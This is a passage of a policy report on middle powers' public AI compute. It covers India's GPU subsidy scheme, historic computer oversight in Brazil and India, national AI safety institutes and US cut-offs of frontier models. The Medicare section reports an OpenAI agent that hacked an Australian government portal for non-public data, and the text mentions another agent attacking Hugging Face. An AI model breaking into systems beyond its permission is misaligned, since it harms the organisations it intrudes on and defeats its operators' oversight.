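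The subsidy figures somewhat exaggerate how unequally India shares out computing, because the state can pay up to 100% of the cost for a start-up building a foundation model but only 40% for other work. If every model builder received the full subsidy and everyone else received 40%, the model builders would have about two-thirds of the computing by value. Their true share is probably higher, because the award to one of them, Sarvam, covered only 40% of its ₹2.47 billion bill.

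Universities may also have done better than the 0.8% suggests. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* names BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, as the largest beneficiary, with ₹9 billion to ₹9.9 billion. The lower figure would be about 70% of all the subsidy in ThePrint's count. The higher figure can't all be compute subsidy, because adding Sarvam's award would bring it above the total for all the model builders. If IMPRI is roughly right, most of the money went to a university-led project, though this did little for researchers outside it.

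These amounts are promises, and the state had paid much less by early 2026. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) describes more than ₹11 billion in compute subsidies as "disbursed", over 85% of it for generative AI models. But veda.ng cites a parliamentary answer showing that IndiaAI had received only ₹4 billion for all its activities by 9 February 2026. The total promised can also fall. A May 2026 copy of IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gives ₹13.3 billion, more than ThePrint found in October, so some projects may have lapsed or shrunk.

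### How much of the computing do people use?

*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reported a minister's statement that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. That is less than 3% of the roughly 333 million GPU-hours that 38,000 GPUs would supply if they ran all year.

The figure of 9.3 million GPU-hours almost certainly leaves out the largest users. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs could use that many hours in about 95 days, and over six months they would use nearly 18 million. The award's price fits this estimate, since ₹2.47 billion for 18 million hours is ₹137 an hour, close to the monthly rate for an H100. The minister also listed 20 foundation-model proposals separately from the 237 projects, so the 9.3 million hours probably exclude them.

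They may exclude other work too. By ThePrint's count, everyone except the model builders had about ₹2.2 billion in subsidy, or about ₹230 an hour if spread over 9.3 million hours. But a 40% subsidy on even Nvidia's B200, which costs ₹323 an hour, is only ₹129 an hour. Either the subsidy also pays for a lot of storage and other services, or the official total is missing many hours, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to how busy the GPUs are.

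Counting GPUs gives a better estimate. In March 2026, TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* reported that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal. According to veda.ng, which cites an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, the suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. The scheme had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were using 7,418.

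Takshashila counted 15,114 GPUs in use in early 2026, and the Centre for Society and Policy found that the scheme had allocated 22,754 by November 2025. The counts probably differ because some sources include every GPU ever allocated, even those whose users have finished, while others include only the GPUs that are running. Suppliers had also committed GPUs they had not yet installed. If the only working GPUs were the 17,374 that Outlook Business reported, 7,418 would be a utilisation rate of 43%, which is low but almost twice 22%.

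### Unused GPUs during a shortage

By October 2026 the government was worried about the suppliers. An official said there was "not enough uptake" in India, and that suppliers could sell computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates until domestic demand grew (Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026)). Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian companies that could not get enough GPUs. A co-founder of the payments company Juspay said suppliers had told the company to expect a wait of three to six months, and investors said access was now a bigger problem than price.

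Both accounts could be true, because companies short of GPUs can't always use the public ones. An established company like Juspay may not qualify for the scheme. Some firms in the second report were buying GPU cards for their own machines, which a rental scheme can't supply. A start-up that does qualify may want its GPUs for longer than the scheme allows. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), complained of a seven-day cap on leases, which makes it risky to start a long job. The cap evidently didn't apply to Sarvam, which had its GPUs for six months.

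Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that researchers also need service reliable enough to plan around, and cited past failures at AIRAWAT, a state-owned supercomputer. He added that a large part of the GPU pool is better suited to running models than training them. However, more than two-thirds of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round of bidding were H100s, which are well suited to training.

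Letting suppliers sell unused time abroad makes sense, because a GPU loses value whether or not anyone uses it. But suppliers may then neglect Indian users. The official said foreign customers would have to pay more than the portal's price, so a supplier would earn more by renting a GPU to a foreign company than to an Indian laboratory. India could prevent this neglect by giving approved domestic users priority access to the GPUs.

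India's government is also changing how it buys compute. For the next 10,000 GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive. This shifts the risk of weak demand from suppliers to the state. At the average price of ₹115 an hour, the time would cost about ₹10 billion a year, roughly the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget for 2026–27. The final cost depends on the type of chip and how much users pay, but India could end up paying for many idle GPUs. The reform could work well if the government also approves users faster, but otherwise it would mostly help suppliers.

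### A few strong teams or many small ones?

Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Singh that India should give its subsidised GPUs to a few deserving start-ups, academic consortia and research laboratories, because the benefits of scale are so large for frontier models. Subbarao would instead start with a basic allocation for researchers in fields such as Indian languages and AI safety, with as little paperwork as possible. Start-ups with useful products would also get a first allocation, and could get more if they showed results. Subbarao worries that if GPUs were given out first come, first served, institutions with staff who are good at writing proposals would get most of them.

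Balaji is right that large models need many GPUs at once. India would have had to give up on training such models if it had divided Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs evenly among 512 laboratories. Each laboratory would have had eight GPUs and would have needed at least 25 years to supply the GPU-hours that SK Telecom used for its first model, even if the model could fit on so few.

But 4,096 GPUs are far too few to reach the frontier, so the benefits of scale there are a weak reason to concentrate India's computing. The better reason is that a capable team can use them to build a decent model for Indian languages, and its engineers can learn things they could not learn on eight GPUs. Among the recipients the government chose, Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and others have released speech and video models.

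Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate priority but object to spending most of the money on them. An industry also needs companies that make chips, applications, data collections and security tools, and nobody can know in advance which will succeed. They want a policy that allows a very large number of experiments, including ones that fail. They think India's committees should answer for how open and accessible the process is, as well as for the quality of the teams they choose.

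So far, India has not really had to choose between the two approaches. With thousands of GPUs unused, the government could have given small users much more computing time without taking any from Sarvam or BharatGen. Tripling the subsidies for researchers and students, which were about ₹101 million, would have added less than 2% to the total. The choice will become harder if demand catches up with supply, or if model builders need connected clusters of many thousands of GPUs. For now, slow approvals and the 60% that users must pay seem to exclude more people than the awards to large teams do.

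Takshashila proposes vouchers that users could spend with any approved cloud company, Indian or foreign, on condition that they publish the resulting models and data. This would be quicker for users, who could rent GPUs as soon as they had a voucher. Someone would still have to decide who gets one, and some of the money would go to Amazon or Microsoft.

Requiring recipients to publish their work may matter more than the vouchers. A government that concentrates its compute can still spread AI capability if the few recipients release what they build. Recipients of support for foundation models keep the intellectual property, and Takshashila notes that the portal doesn't require users to share their models or data. A large award to BharatGen would do more for the 500 laboratories without large awards if they could download and adapt its models.

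### Sarvam's Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam began selling access to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, through its service. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) calls the company the poster child for India's effort to build AI for its own languages and cultures. Critics asked why a company with privileged access to public GPUs was building a business on foreign models.

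The government denied any misuse of public support, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). In Sarvam's defense, it said the support was for developing Indian models and was unrelated to the company's commercial services. Sarvam said the commercial service ran on GPUs it had bought with private investment.

If that is accurate, Sarvam has not broken the terms of its support. But the state paid 40% of the cost of training Sarvam's models, which left the company with more of its own money for other things, including GPUs. Investors have still put in far more than the state. The subsidy was worth about $11 million, while Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion.

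The state may also get a stake of 1 to 2% in the company, because it gave the subsidy in return for convertible instruments. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The government would make a profit on paper, though it could not easily sell shares in its own AI champion.

As with Naver's encoder in South Korea, using a downloaded Chinese model need not mean losing control of it. Indian users probably have more control this way than if they sent their questions to an American company's service. But Sarvam's decision to offer Chinese models suggests that it does not expect its own to satisfy all its customers. That is discouraging for anyone who hoped public compute would soon give India a full substitute for foreign models.

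Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think the critics' questions are fair but miss the bigger problem, which is that India has done too little to create an industry around its chosen companies. Selling access to models might help. Many Indian start-ups want to run models without training any, and Kate estimates that more than 60% of those asking for GPUs want them for running models. A cheap, reliable Indian service for running open models could reach more of these companies than another large training award.

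### Is India unusual?

Other public schemes are harder to judge because many publish their rules or targets but not who received how much compute. Several entries in the CNAS index are examples.

The African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town comes closest to a scheme for many small users. It aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third, at five or more institutions. Its $4.2 million infrastructure grant comes to about $14,000 for each of those 300 users. In India, the average award to a model builder was worth about $7.6 million, more than Cape Town's whole grant. The initiative has not yet published its rules for pricing or allocating computing time. Its target for the number of users doesn't prevent concentration, since one user could take half the capacity while the other 299 shared the rest.

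France relies on peer institutions and national rules that predate the AI boom. Academic and industrial researchers can apply to use Adastra2, part of a national supercomputer in Montpellier, through the same framework that allots time on France's other public machines. Adastra2 has only 112 AMD accelerators. Running all year, they would supply about a million accelerator-hours, roughly an eighteenth of Sarvam's six-month award, though the chips are not identical. Dividing this time evenly would still do little for anyone who wanted to train a large model.

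Spain's 1HealthAI, one of the European Union's planned AI Factories, restricts access by subject. It will offer free support to companies and research centres working on human, animal or environmental health. The restriction would exclude many users, but a hospital with little AI expertise might benefit more from this support than from a voucher. The centre has no record yet of who benefits.

South Korea concentrates its computing more openly than India does, by making teams compete repeatedly to keep their share. India chose Sarvam in a competition, but committees have mostly decided its later awards proposal by proposal. Korea's approach makes it easier for the public to see whether a large award is producing results, although the Motif case shows that people can disagree about what counts as a good result.

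These schemes are too different to rank by concentration. Comparing them properly would require each government to publish the computing time that every recipient requested, received and used, along with the applications it rejected. India already publishes part of this and could add the hours used fairly easily, since suppliers need those figures to bill.

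## Does building its own computing help a government oversee the technology?

A government that funds AI also has to oversee it. Its oversight capacity is its ability to inspect and test a technology, question the suppliers and set terms they have to accept. Supporters of sovereign AI sometimes argue that a state needs its own computing industry to do this well. But a state might also learn what it needs by buying computers carefully, auditing the bills and hiring people who understand the machines. Brazil and India tried both approaches, so their experience can help us tell which knowledge came from building computers and which came from buying, auditing and hiring.

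### CAPRE and SEI in Brazil

According to *Reserva de Mercado* (Marques 1999), CAPRE, the agency that created Brazil's market reserve, began with the modest task of rationalising the federal government's own use of computers. *Entre burocratas e especialistas* (Vianna 2016), a history of Brazil's state computing bodies from 1958 to 1979, follows their work from managing machines and training staff to coordinating a new industry. By the time CAPRE set terms for manufacturers, it had already spent years working on the government's needs as a computer buyer.

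CAPRE also drew on a network of professors, military engineers and managers of state data-processing companies, who met at conferences and argued about policy in a specialist magazine. Some had learned by taking foreign machines apart. Engineers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro built an add-on processor that made IBM's 1130 computer faster at arithmetic, so its users could put off replacing it. Serpro, the finance ministry's data-processing company, needed clerks to type in tax returns twice to catch errors, and Brazilian engineers designed a system for this without video screens that cost less than the multinationals' versions. In both cases the state could turn down a supplier's offer because someone in Brazil had built an alternative.

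This arrangement ended after General Figueiredo, the head of the military regime's intelligence service, became president in 1979. A commission that included colonels from the service investigated CAPRE and its network, interrogating people and tapping their phones. The government then replaced CAPRE with SEI, and colonels from the commission ran the new agency for most of the next decade. Marques reports that the conferences and the magazine narrowed to purely technical subjects, so the agency lost its best-informed critics.

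He blames this loss for SEI's biggest mistake, which was to apply CAPRE's minicomputer procedures to microcomputers with little public debate. CAPRE had written those procedures for machines that specialists bought for large organisations, but microcomputers sold to a much wider public that cared more about price. SEI's staff also spent much of their time policing imports.

Marques belonged to CAPRE's network, so he has reason to blame the colonels. The break was also less complete than he suggests, since important members of CAPRE's group stayed on at SEI. CAPRE never had to deal with cheap microcomputers, so we can't know whether it would have done better. Still, a growing domestic industry evidently didn't guarantee better oversight, since Brazilian companies were making many more computers in the mid-1980s than in 1979, while the government was hearing less from independent experts.

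### How India's auditors examined IBM

India's inquiry into IBM began in April 1968, when the national auditor questioned a 1966 contract that set prices in dollars for payment in rupees, even for equipment made in India. When India devalued the rupee in June 1966, IBM raised its rupee prices by 57.5%. *Department of Electronics* (1976), a report by parliament's Public Accounts Committee, also gives IBM's defence that it had made cumulative losses in India from 1951 to 1965 and had already been considering a 67.6% increase to earn a 10% return. IBM refunded only part of the extra money, for the period up to the end of 1968.

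The auditors later found that the state railways were making poor use of their IBM computers and had paid Rs 3,712 each for disc packs, a form of removable storage. IBM had told customs that the packs were worth about Rs 500 each. Even allowing for a supplier's other costs, the sevenfold difference justified more questions.

The members of parliament then looked at computers across the government. By August 1974, IBM had supplied 143 of the country's 217 installations, and nearly half of all installations were 1401s, a model it had launched fifteen years earlier. A follow-up report, the Public Accounts Committee's *Computerisation in Government Departments* (1977), repeats the finding that rents for reconditioned machines "bore hardly any relationship" to the nominal cost of importing them. It also notes that IBM recovered the cost of a machine over four years, although the machine lasted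 much longer. In 1974, a group of officials from several ministries had seen a case for cutting prices by an estimated 25 to 30%.

That estimate is a better guide to the overcharging than the committee's angrier language, because the officials' job was to study IBM's costs. The committee also made mistakes. It complained that the state had overpaid IBM Rs 3.3 million in customs refunds, but the revenue department replied that it had not yet paid the money.

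The inquiry also showed how little the state knew about its own computers. The committee sent ministries a questionnaire in December 1973 and had no usable answers by the following April. The commerce ministry still hadn't answered fully when the committee finished its report two years later. In response to the inquiry, the government made the Department of Electronics check whether ministries needed the computers they asked for, and required competitive tenders for most purchases.

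Auditing remained useful after IBM left. The Public Accounts Committee (1981) found that tax officials had undercharged the British company ICL by Rs 4.25 million over fourteen tax years.

### Did the knowledge come from building or buying?

India's auditors challenged IBM's prices in April 1968, three years before ECIL, the state manufacturer, installed its first computer. They needed contracts, invoices and customs declarations, not engineers who could design a processor. According to Scroll, IBM's large bills drew the auditor's attention because government departments were its biggest Indian clients. This part of India's oversight therefore came from the government being a large customer with an independent auditor.

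Technical security was different because it required engineering knowledge. The committee worried that someone could remotely extract government data from computers, and it wanted local engineers to fit hardware and software locks to machines supplied by foreign companies. Officials admitted that the home ministry, which was responsible for government security, lacked the skills to do this. An auditor could not have done it either, but engineers who maintained foreign computers or people trained at a university might have known enough.

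Domestic skills also made it easier to bargain with suppliers. The committee thought India would lose nothing if IBM left, because the country had plenty of skilled people. That was too optimistic about manufacturing but about right for maintenance. In Brazil, too, technical work gave the state alternatives to what suppliers offered. Much of that work took place in universities and state data-processing centres before Brazil closed its market, so the country could have had these benefits without the market reserve.

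### What does a government need to examine an AI model?

AI models are hard to audit because their developers can't predict everything they will do. Evaluators have to run a model many times on well-chosen tasks, which requires skilled staff, access to the model and computing power.

Access matters most for closed models, which run on the developer's computers and receive evaluators' tasks over the internet. To test thoroughly, evaluators may also need a version without the usual safeguards, records of the model's reasoning, or time with it before release, none of which a government can get by buying GPUs.

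Evaluators can do much more without permission when a model is open-weight. They can study its internal workings, or train it further to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. They need their own computing power for this, or at least rented GPUs.

Most tests need little computing compared with training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), while running the model takes about two. If a model learned from D tokens and the tests use T tokens:

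test compute ÷ training compute = 2T ÷ 6D = T ÷ 3D

Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 tasks and let it try each one ten times, with a million tokens per attempt, for a total of 10 billion tokens. If the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the tests take about one three-thousandth of the training compute. For a training run the size of SK Telecom's first, which used about 2.7 million GPU-hours, the tests would take about 900 GPU-hours. Chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them, but even if the tests took ten times as many GPU-hours, 64 GPUs could finish them in six days.

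Actual costs roughly match this. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, ran 21,730 tests on nine models for about $40,000. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the chips and energy for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million, a thousand times as much. Frontier models now cost more to train, but tests have also become more expensive, and a serious attempt to break a model's safeguards can take experts weeks.

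The largest open models also need a lot of memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, so a single copy would need three servers, or 24 GPUs. A middle power could easily set aside that many, but a university department might not have them.

### What do national AI institutes do?

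Several middle powers have set up institutes to test AI models and study their risks. The figures for these institutes come from the governments' own announcements, and some will have changed.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science and technology department | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Canada | Industry department | C$50 million over five years from 2024 |
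| Singapore | A university research centre | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 |
| Australia | Industry department | A$29.9 million announced in 2025 |
| South Korea | A state-funded research institute | About 30 staff planned for 2025 |
| Japan | A government technology agency | About 30 staff in 2025 |
| India | A network of universities and other bodies | About ₹205 million over five years for all safe-AI work |

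Britain's AI Security Institute has the clearest claim on public compute, through its guaranteed share of the national AI Research Resource. It has tested frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, but this testing depends more on access to the models than on British GPUs. Its own computing matters more for experiments that can't be done by sending questions to a company's chatbot. In 2025 its researchers and the non-profit group EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text about biological threats from the training data. It was then much harder to teach these models the removed material than to teach it to ordinary models.

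The smaller institutes can do useful work with much less computing power. In a joint exercise published in 2025, Singapore, Japan and several partners tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and had people check the automated scoring. The scarce resource was people who knew the languages well enough to recognise a harmful answer.

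India's budget suggests that a country can spend heavily on AI without spending much on examining it. The IndiaAI Mission set aside about 0.2% of its budget for safe and trusted AI, while the compute subsidy for one company, Sarvam, was nearly five times that amount. India has thousands of unused GPUs, so its AI safety institute is more likely to run short of staff and access to closed models than of chips.

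### The Australian Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending for OpenAI. The company was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

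Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) described OpenAI as waiting nearly three months to disclose the breach. Documents that the government released in November allow a more exact account:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
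| Until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach, possibly some time before 12 August, while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox for public tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm that the portal was vulnerable until 15 September.

Owning 10,000 more GPUs in June would have changed almost nothing about the incident for Australia. The agent was OpenAI's, the weakness was in the portal, and the longest delays came from OpenAI's slow detection and reporting. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, has chapters on safe AI development, incident handling and government cyber security, but none on domestic compute.

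In October, Australian agencies had to take down several government websites and patch them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said afterwards that Australia should use AI to find such flaws before others do. Domestic compute might have helped Australia find these flaws first, because an open-weight model on Australian GPUs could search government software without sending it abroad.

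Australians disagree about how much this matters. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, experts responding to another OpenAI agent's attack on the company Hugging Face called for better control of Australia's own AI and more access to it. But iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports official advice that agencies don't need the most advanced models to stay protected. The Medicare case mostly supports the official advice. Agencies can test a public website and check its logs without AI, and nobody at the portal's agency seems to have noticed the intrusion for nearly three months.

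The location of OpenAI's computers might have mattered more than who owned them. Australian investigators could probably have demanded records more easily if the company had run the agent in a Sydney data centre. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that laws planned for 2027 may include stricter oversight of data centres. But AI companies can run risky tests in another country, so Australia also needs rules that apply to any company serving Australians.

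The government is planning such rules. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that report incidents slowly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI documented the breach, for example, could have saved almost a month, but it would not have shortened the preceding 54 days unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents.

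The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people for this work would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. Public compute could help train them, since researchers learn to test models by running them. But the institute would need to offer them jobs, and companies would need to give them access.

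### Can a state regulate the companies it funds?

A government that owns or funds AI companies has a reason to regulate them leniently. If it fines its national champion or takes an unsafe model off the market, it reduces the value of its own investment and admits that it may have chosen badly.

Brazil had an extreme form of this conflict. Members of the commission that led to SEI also became heads of Cobra, the state-backed computer maker, and Digibrás, a state company for the digital industry. Their former colleagues at SEI decided which products could compete with Cobra's.

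India's conflict was milder, but its officials still found it easier to be strict with a foreign supplier than with Indian ones. The Department of Electronics reviewed ministries' requests for computers and encouraged them to buy suitable Indian machines, even at somewhat higher prices. It also gave development contracts to state companies and controlled CMC, the maintenance company. The Public Accounts Committee, which had examined IBM's prices closely, wanted ministries to buy from state companies first.

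Some current arrangements look similar. India's government may take a stake in Sarvam, and the ministry behind the IndiaAI Mission oversees both the compute subsidies and the safety institute. South Korea's science ministry pays for the national models and also funds the research institute that houses the country's AI safety institute. These arrangements give officials a reason to ignore safety problems, though they don't prove that any have done so.

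The best reply is that money lets a government set conditions before it has passed any law. CAPRE did this with its one-licence rule of 1977. Marques says the minicomputer makers kept their promise to develop later models themselves and were independent of their original licensors within about five years. SEI still had to approve new foreign licences in 1984, but the companies did hire the engineers CAPRE had asked for.

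A government could likewise require every company that receives a large award of public GPUs to let the national institute test its models before release, report serious incidents within days and keep records of what its agents do. These conditions would be a small burden, since the institute needs only a tiny fraction of the computing the company receives. South Korea showed that a funder can be strict when it dropped Naver and Motif from its contest, although its reasons were foreign components and usability, not safety.

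Conditions like these work only for companies that want government support, and only if the government is willing to withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, did not need Australian GPUs to build the agent that entered the Medicare portal. People in most middle powers rely heavily on foreign AI, so funding conditions would not cover many of the models that matter most.

Governments can also reduce the conflict by separating the people who choose which companies to back from those who examine them. India's auditors could embarrass ministries because the auditors did not work for them. Australia plans a dedicated regulator, but the institute that would test models for it belongs to the department responsible for industry. Letting the institute publish its results without the minister's approval would make it harder for the department to protect a favoured company.

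## How far does the old record apply to AI, and which strategies does it favour?

The old computing drives are better evidence of how governments mishandle technology policy than of what a country loses by falling behind in AI. Officials can still back the wrong firm, shield it for too long, or make their own agencies buy from it. But governments now pay for computing in a different way, the equipment ages quickly, and the US government can cut off foreign users of the best American models in an afternoon. These differences make a sovereignty drive safer in some ways than it was in the 1970s and riskier in others.

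### Who pays, and how long do the chips last?

The best reason to expect today's drives to do less damage than Brazil's did is that most governments now buy imported chips and leave companies free to use any AI they like. Taxpayers therefore bear the cost and can see it in the budget, whereas everyone who bought a small computer legally in Brazil bore the costs of its market reserve. Even if the IndiaAI Mission wasted its entire ₹103.7 billion, it would not force Indian banks to use worse models.

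This holds only while governments resist protecting what they have paid for. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warns that a government with a struggling AI champion will be tempted to steer public contracts to it and regulate its foreign rivals more heavily. He says French civil servants already start meetings by struggling with a French substitute for Zoom, then give up and phone instead. He also thinks such champions are dangerous because they fail slowly. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million and keep hearing good news will wait another year before changing course. France did much the same with its computer maker, CII.

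Wasting chips is worse than wasting most public investments because chips lose value so quickly. In a newspaper column, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. If a $400 million cluster lost its value evenly over eight years, each idle year would cost $50 million. One advantage of this short life is that a government has to decide every few years whether to buy again, whereas Brazil's 1984 law fixed its policy until 1992.

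Sahdev, a physicist, goes further, arguing that computing gets cheaper anyway, so a subsidy mostly buys a few years' head start. He would spend India's next rupee on things that will not be available later, such as recordings of unwritten languages. The French case gives his view some support, since the research institute IRIA outlasted every machine the Plan Calcul paid for.

But falling costs help only countries that can wait. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that this year's best model may be very cheap next year, but the best model available then will probably cost more than this year's does now. Sahdev's advice therefore suits a country that needs good AI for schools and courts better than one that needs the newest model to defend its networks.

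### A cheap start and an expensive frontier

Latecomers in the 1970s had to buy a licence or take a foreign machine apart. Today a small team can download an open-weight model and start adapting it the same day. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, though still a form of dependence. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), cheap Chinese open models also weaken the commercial case for paying to reproduce another general-purpose model.

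Developers could stop releasing new open models. Leicht doubts that American developers can earn back their costs while giving impressive models away, and he asks whether China would keep releasing its own once other countries relied on them. Models already downloaded would still work, so a country would fall behind gradually and have some time to react.

Reaching the frontier, however, has become far more expensive. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates what a group of allied democracies would need to build a frontier model together over four years.

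| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other help for people affected | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
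| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |

These items come to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says his chip figures could be far off but thinks they are the right order of magnitude. Brookings expects the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026. At $125 billion a year, the project would cost slightly less than the average for those five companies.

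The nearest earlier equivalent to a frontier AI project was IBM's System/360, which cost $5 billion, or roughly $50 billion in today's money. No European government came close to matching that spending. A frontier project would cost about ten times as much, so the earlier failures to catch up with IBM across a whole system are an even stronger warning for AI.

### What would Brazil's lag mean in AI?

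Luzio and Greenstein found that Brazilian PCs trailed American ones by three to five years in what a buyer got for the money. Suppose the cost of a given AI capability falls by a factor of g each year. A buyer who is L years behind then pays this multiple of the current price for the same work:

cost multiple = g^L

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives figures we can use for g. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is 286-fold in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. For other capabilities, the report gives annual falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold.

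Those measurements end in 2024 and the pace may have changed, so the table also includes a cautious 3-fold fall. The table's first row uses the rate at which quality-adjusted PC prices fell in Brazil. The shorter lags come from Leicht, who put fast followers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. A podcast interview recorded in June, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), gives a lag of about four months for open models, and Leicht expects that lag to grow.

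| Annual fall in cost | 4 months behind | 9 months behind | 3 years behind | 5 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39-fold (Brazilian PCs) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 3-fold (cautious) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 27 | 243 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 | 5.2 | 729 | 59,000 |
| 19-fold | 2.7 | 9.1 | 6,900 | 2.5 million |

Even on the cautious assumption, a hospital three years behind would pay $27,000 for work that costs $1,000 abroad. People would go without rather than pay the largest of these amounts.

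The multiples also leave out AI capabilities that no one could buy a few years ago. A three-year lag would take a country back to December 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and a five-year lag would take it back to a year before ChatGPT. Closing a national market to foreign AI would therefore do much more harm than closing one to foreign PCs, at least if domestic developers fell as far behind as Brazil's manufacturers did.

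Middle powers are far from that position while they can import models or download open ones. They would reach it only by blocking both, or by losing access to both for years. A lag of four to nine months is a nuisance for most uses, and many companies take longer than that to adopt a new model.

### The cut-offs of 2026

India kept IBM's machines running for years after the company left, but a country that rents a frontier model over the internet would have nothing to keep running if it lost access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and repair software flaws, and limited access to selected organisations. Leicht describes allied governments finding only American corporations on the list of partners. When Anthropic proposed to widen access, the US government intervened over security and a shortage of computing power, according to Asterisk's *Beware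 the Permanent Periphery*. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start.

Anthropic then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its more restricted public counterpart, Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

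The government soon let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

Losing the newest model for 18 days is trivial compared with a three-year lag, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. The two-month head start matters more, but mainly in fields where someone can use it at once. Leicht gives the example of an AI that discovers a better material. A few months' lead matters little if a factory needs 24 months to start making it. A bank that has to wait two months for a tool that can find its security holes is in more trouble, especially if attackers get a similar tool first.

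Allies should worry more about how the order came about than how long it lasted. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access. Leicht thinks officials in Washington were dealing with a domestic security dispute and hardly considered allies. If so, good behaviour by an ally could have done little to prevent the cut-off. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by July Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable in cybersecurity.

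Companies may also withhold models on their own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. OpenAI soon followed with a limited release of its own cybersecurity model, according to Asterisk. Leicht writes that Anthropic has also limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models.

If the companies went further and kept their best models entirely to themselves, a promise to treat foreign customers like American ones wouldn't help them, because American customers would have no access either. Developers of open models would suffer too, because they often rely on distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which requires access to the stronger model.

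These events are a good reason to keep a fallback, such as an open-weight model ready to run on chips inside the country. They are a weaker reason to build a national frontier model, because the fallback would already cover most of what a hospital or tax office does. Cyber defence is the hardest use for a fallback to cover, since an older model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer one can find.

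### Import frontier AI and bargain for access

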